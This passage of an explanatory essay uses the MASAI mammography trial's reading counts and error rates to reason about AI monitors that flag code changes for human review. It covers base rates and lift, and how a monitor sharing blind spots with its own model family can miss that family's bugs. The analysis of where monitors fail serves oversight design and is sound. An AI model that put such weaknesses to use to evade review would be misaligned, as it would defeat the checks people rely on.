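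Every mammogram in MASAI got at least one human reading, even if the AI gave it a low score. In the first 80,000 women, reading only the examinations with the top score, twice each, would have taken about 5,750 readings and found 208 cancers, slightly more than the 203 that the standard arm found with 83,231 readings. It would also have missed the 36 cancers that single readings found among the other examinations. A program limited to 5,750 readings should use them on the top score, but one that can read every examination once has good reason to keep doing so. The same applies to a software team deciding whether to leave changes unread when its AI monitor hasn't flagged them.

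If faults were rarer, the lift would be the same, but most checks would find nothing. Based on the trial's figures and the earlier finding on interval cancers, the mammography AI flags about 77% of cancers and 6.6% of healthy women. If a code monitor had the same error rates and only one change in 10,000 contained the fault, about one in 860 flagged changes would be faulty. A team with 500 reviews would find 0.6 faults on average by following the warnings and 0.05 by reviewing at random. Directed checking would still be far better, but the team would most likely find nothing either way and could go years without learning whether the monitor works.

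Blind spots that the monitor shares with the system it checks are a more serious obstacle. The mammography AI learned from over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, including some that radiologists had missed although they were visible on earlier mammograms, so its training covered mistakes of the people it would assist. A language model that reviews code from its own model family has no such advantage unless somebody collects the bugs that the family tends to miss. If the monitor flags only 5% of those bugs but 6.6% of sound changes, its lift for those bugs is about 0.75, and reviewing the changes it flags finds fewer of them than reviewing the same number at random.

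Both field studies could also count failures that the checkers hadn't found. Swedish doctors diagnosed interval cancers regardless of what the AI or the radiologists had concluded, and workers got hurt whether or not an inspector had come. A software team has bug reports from users, which reveal crashes fairly well but may never expose a subtle security hole.
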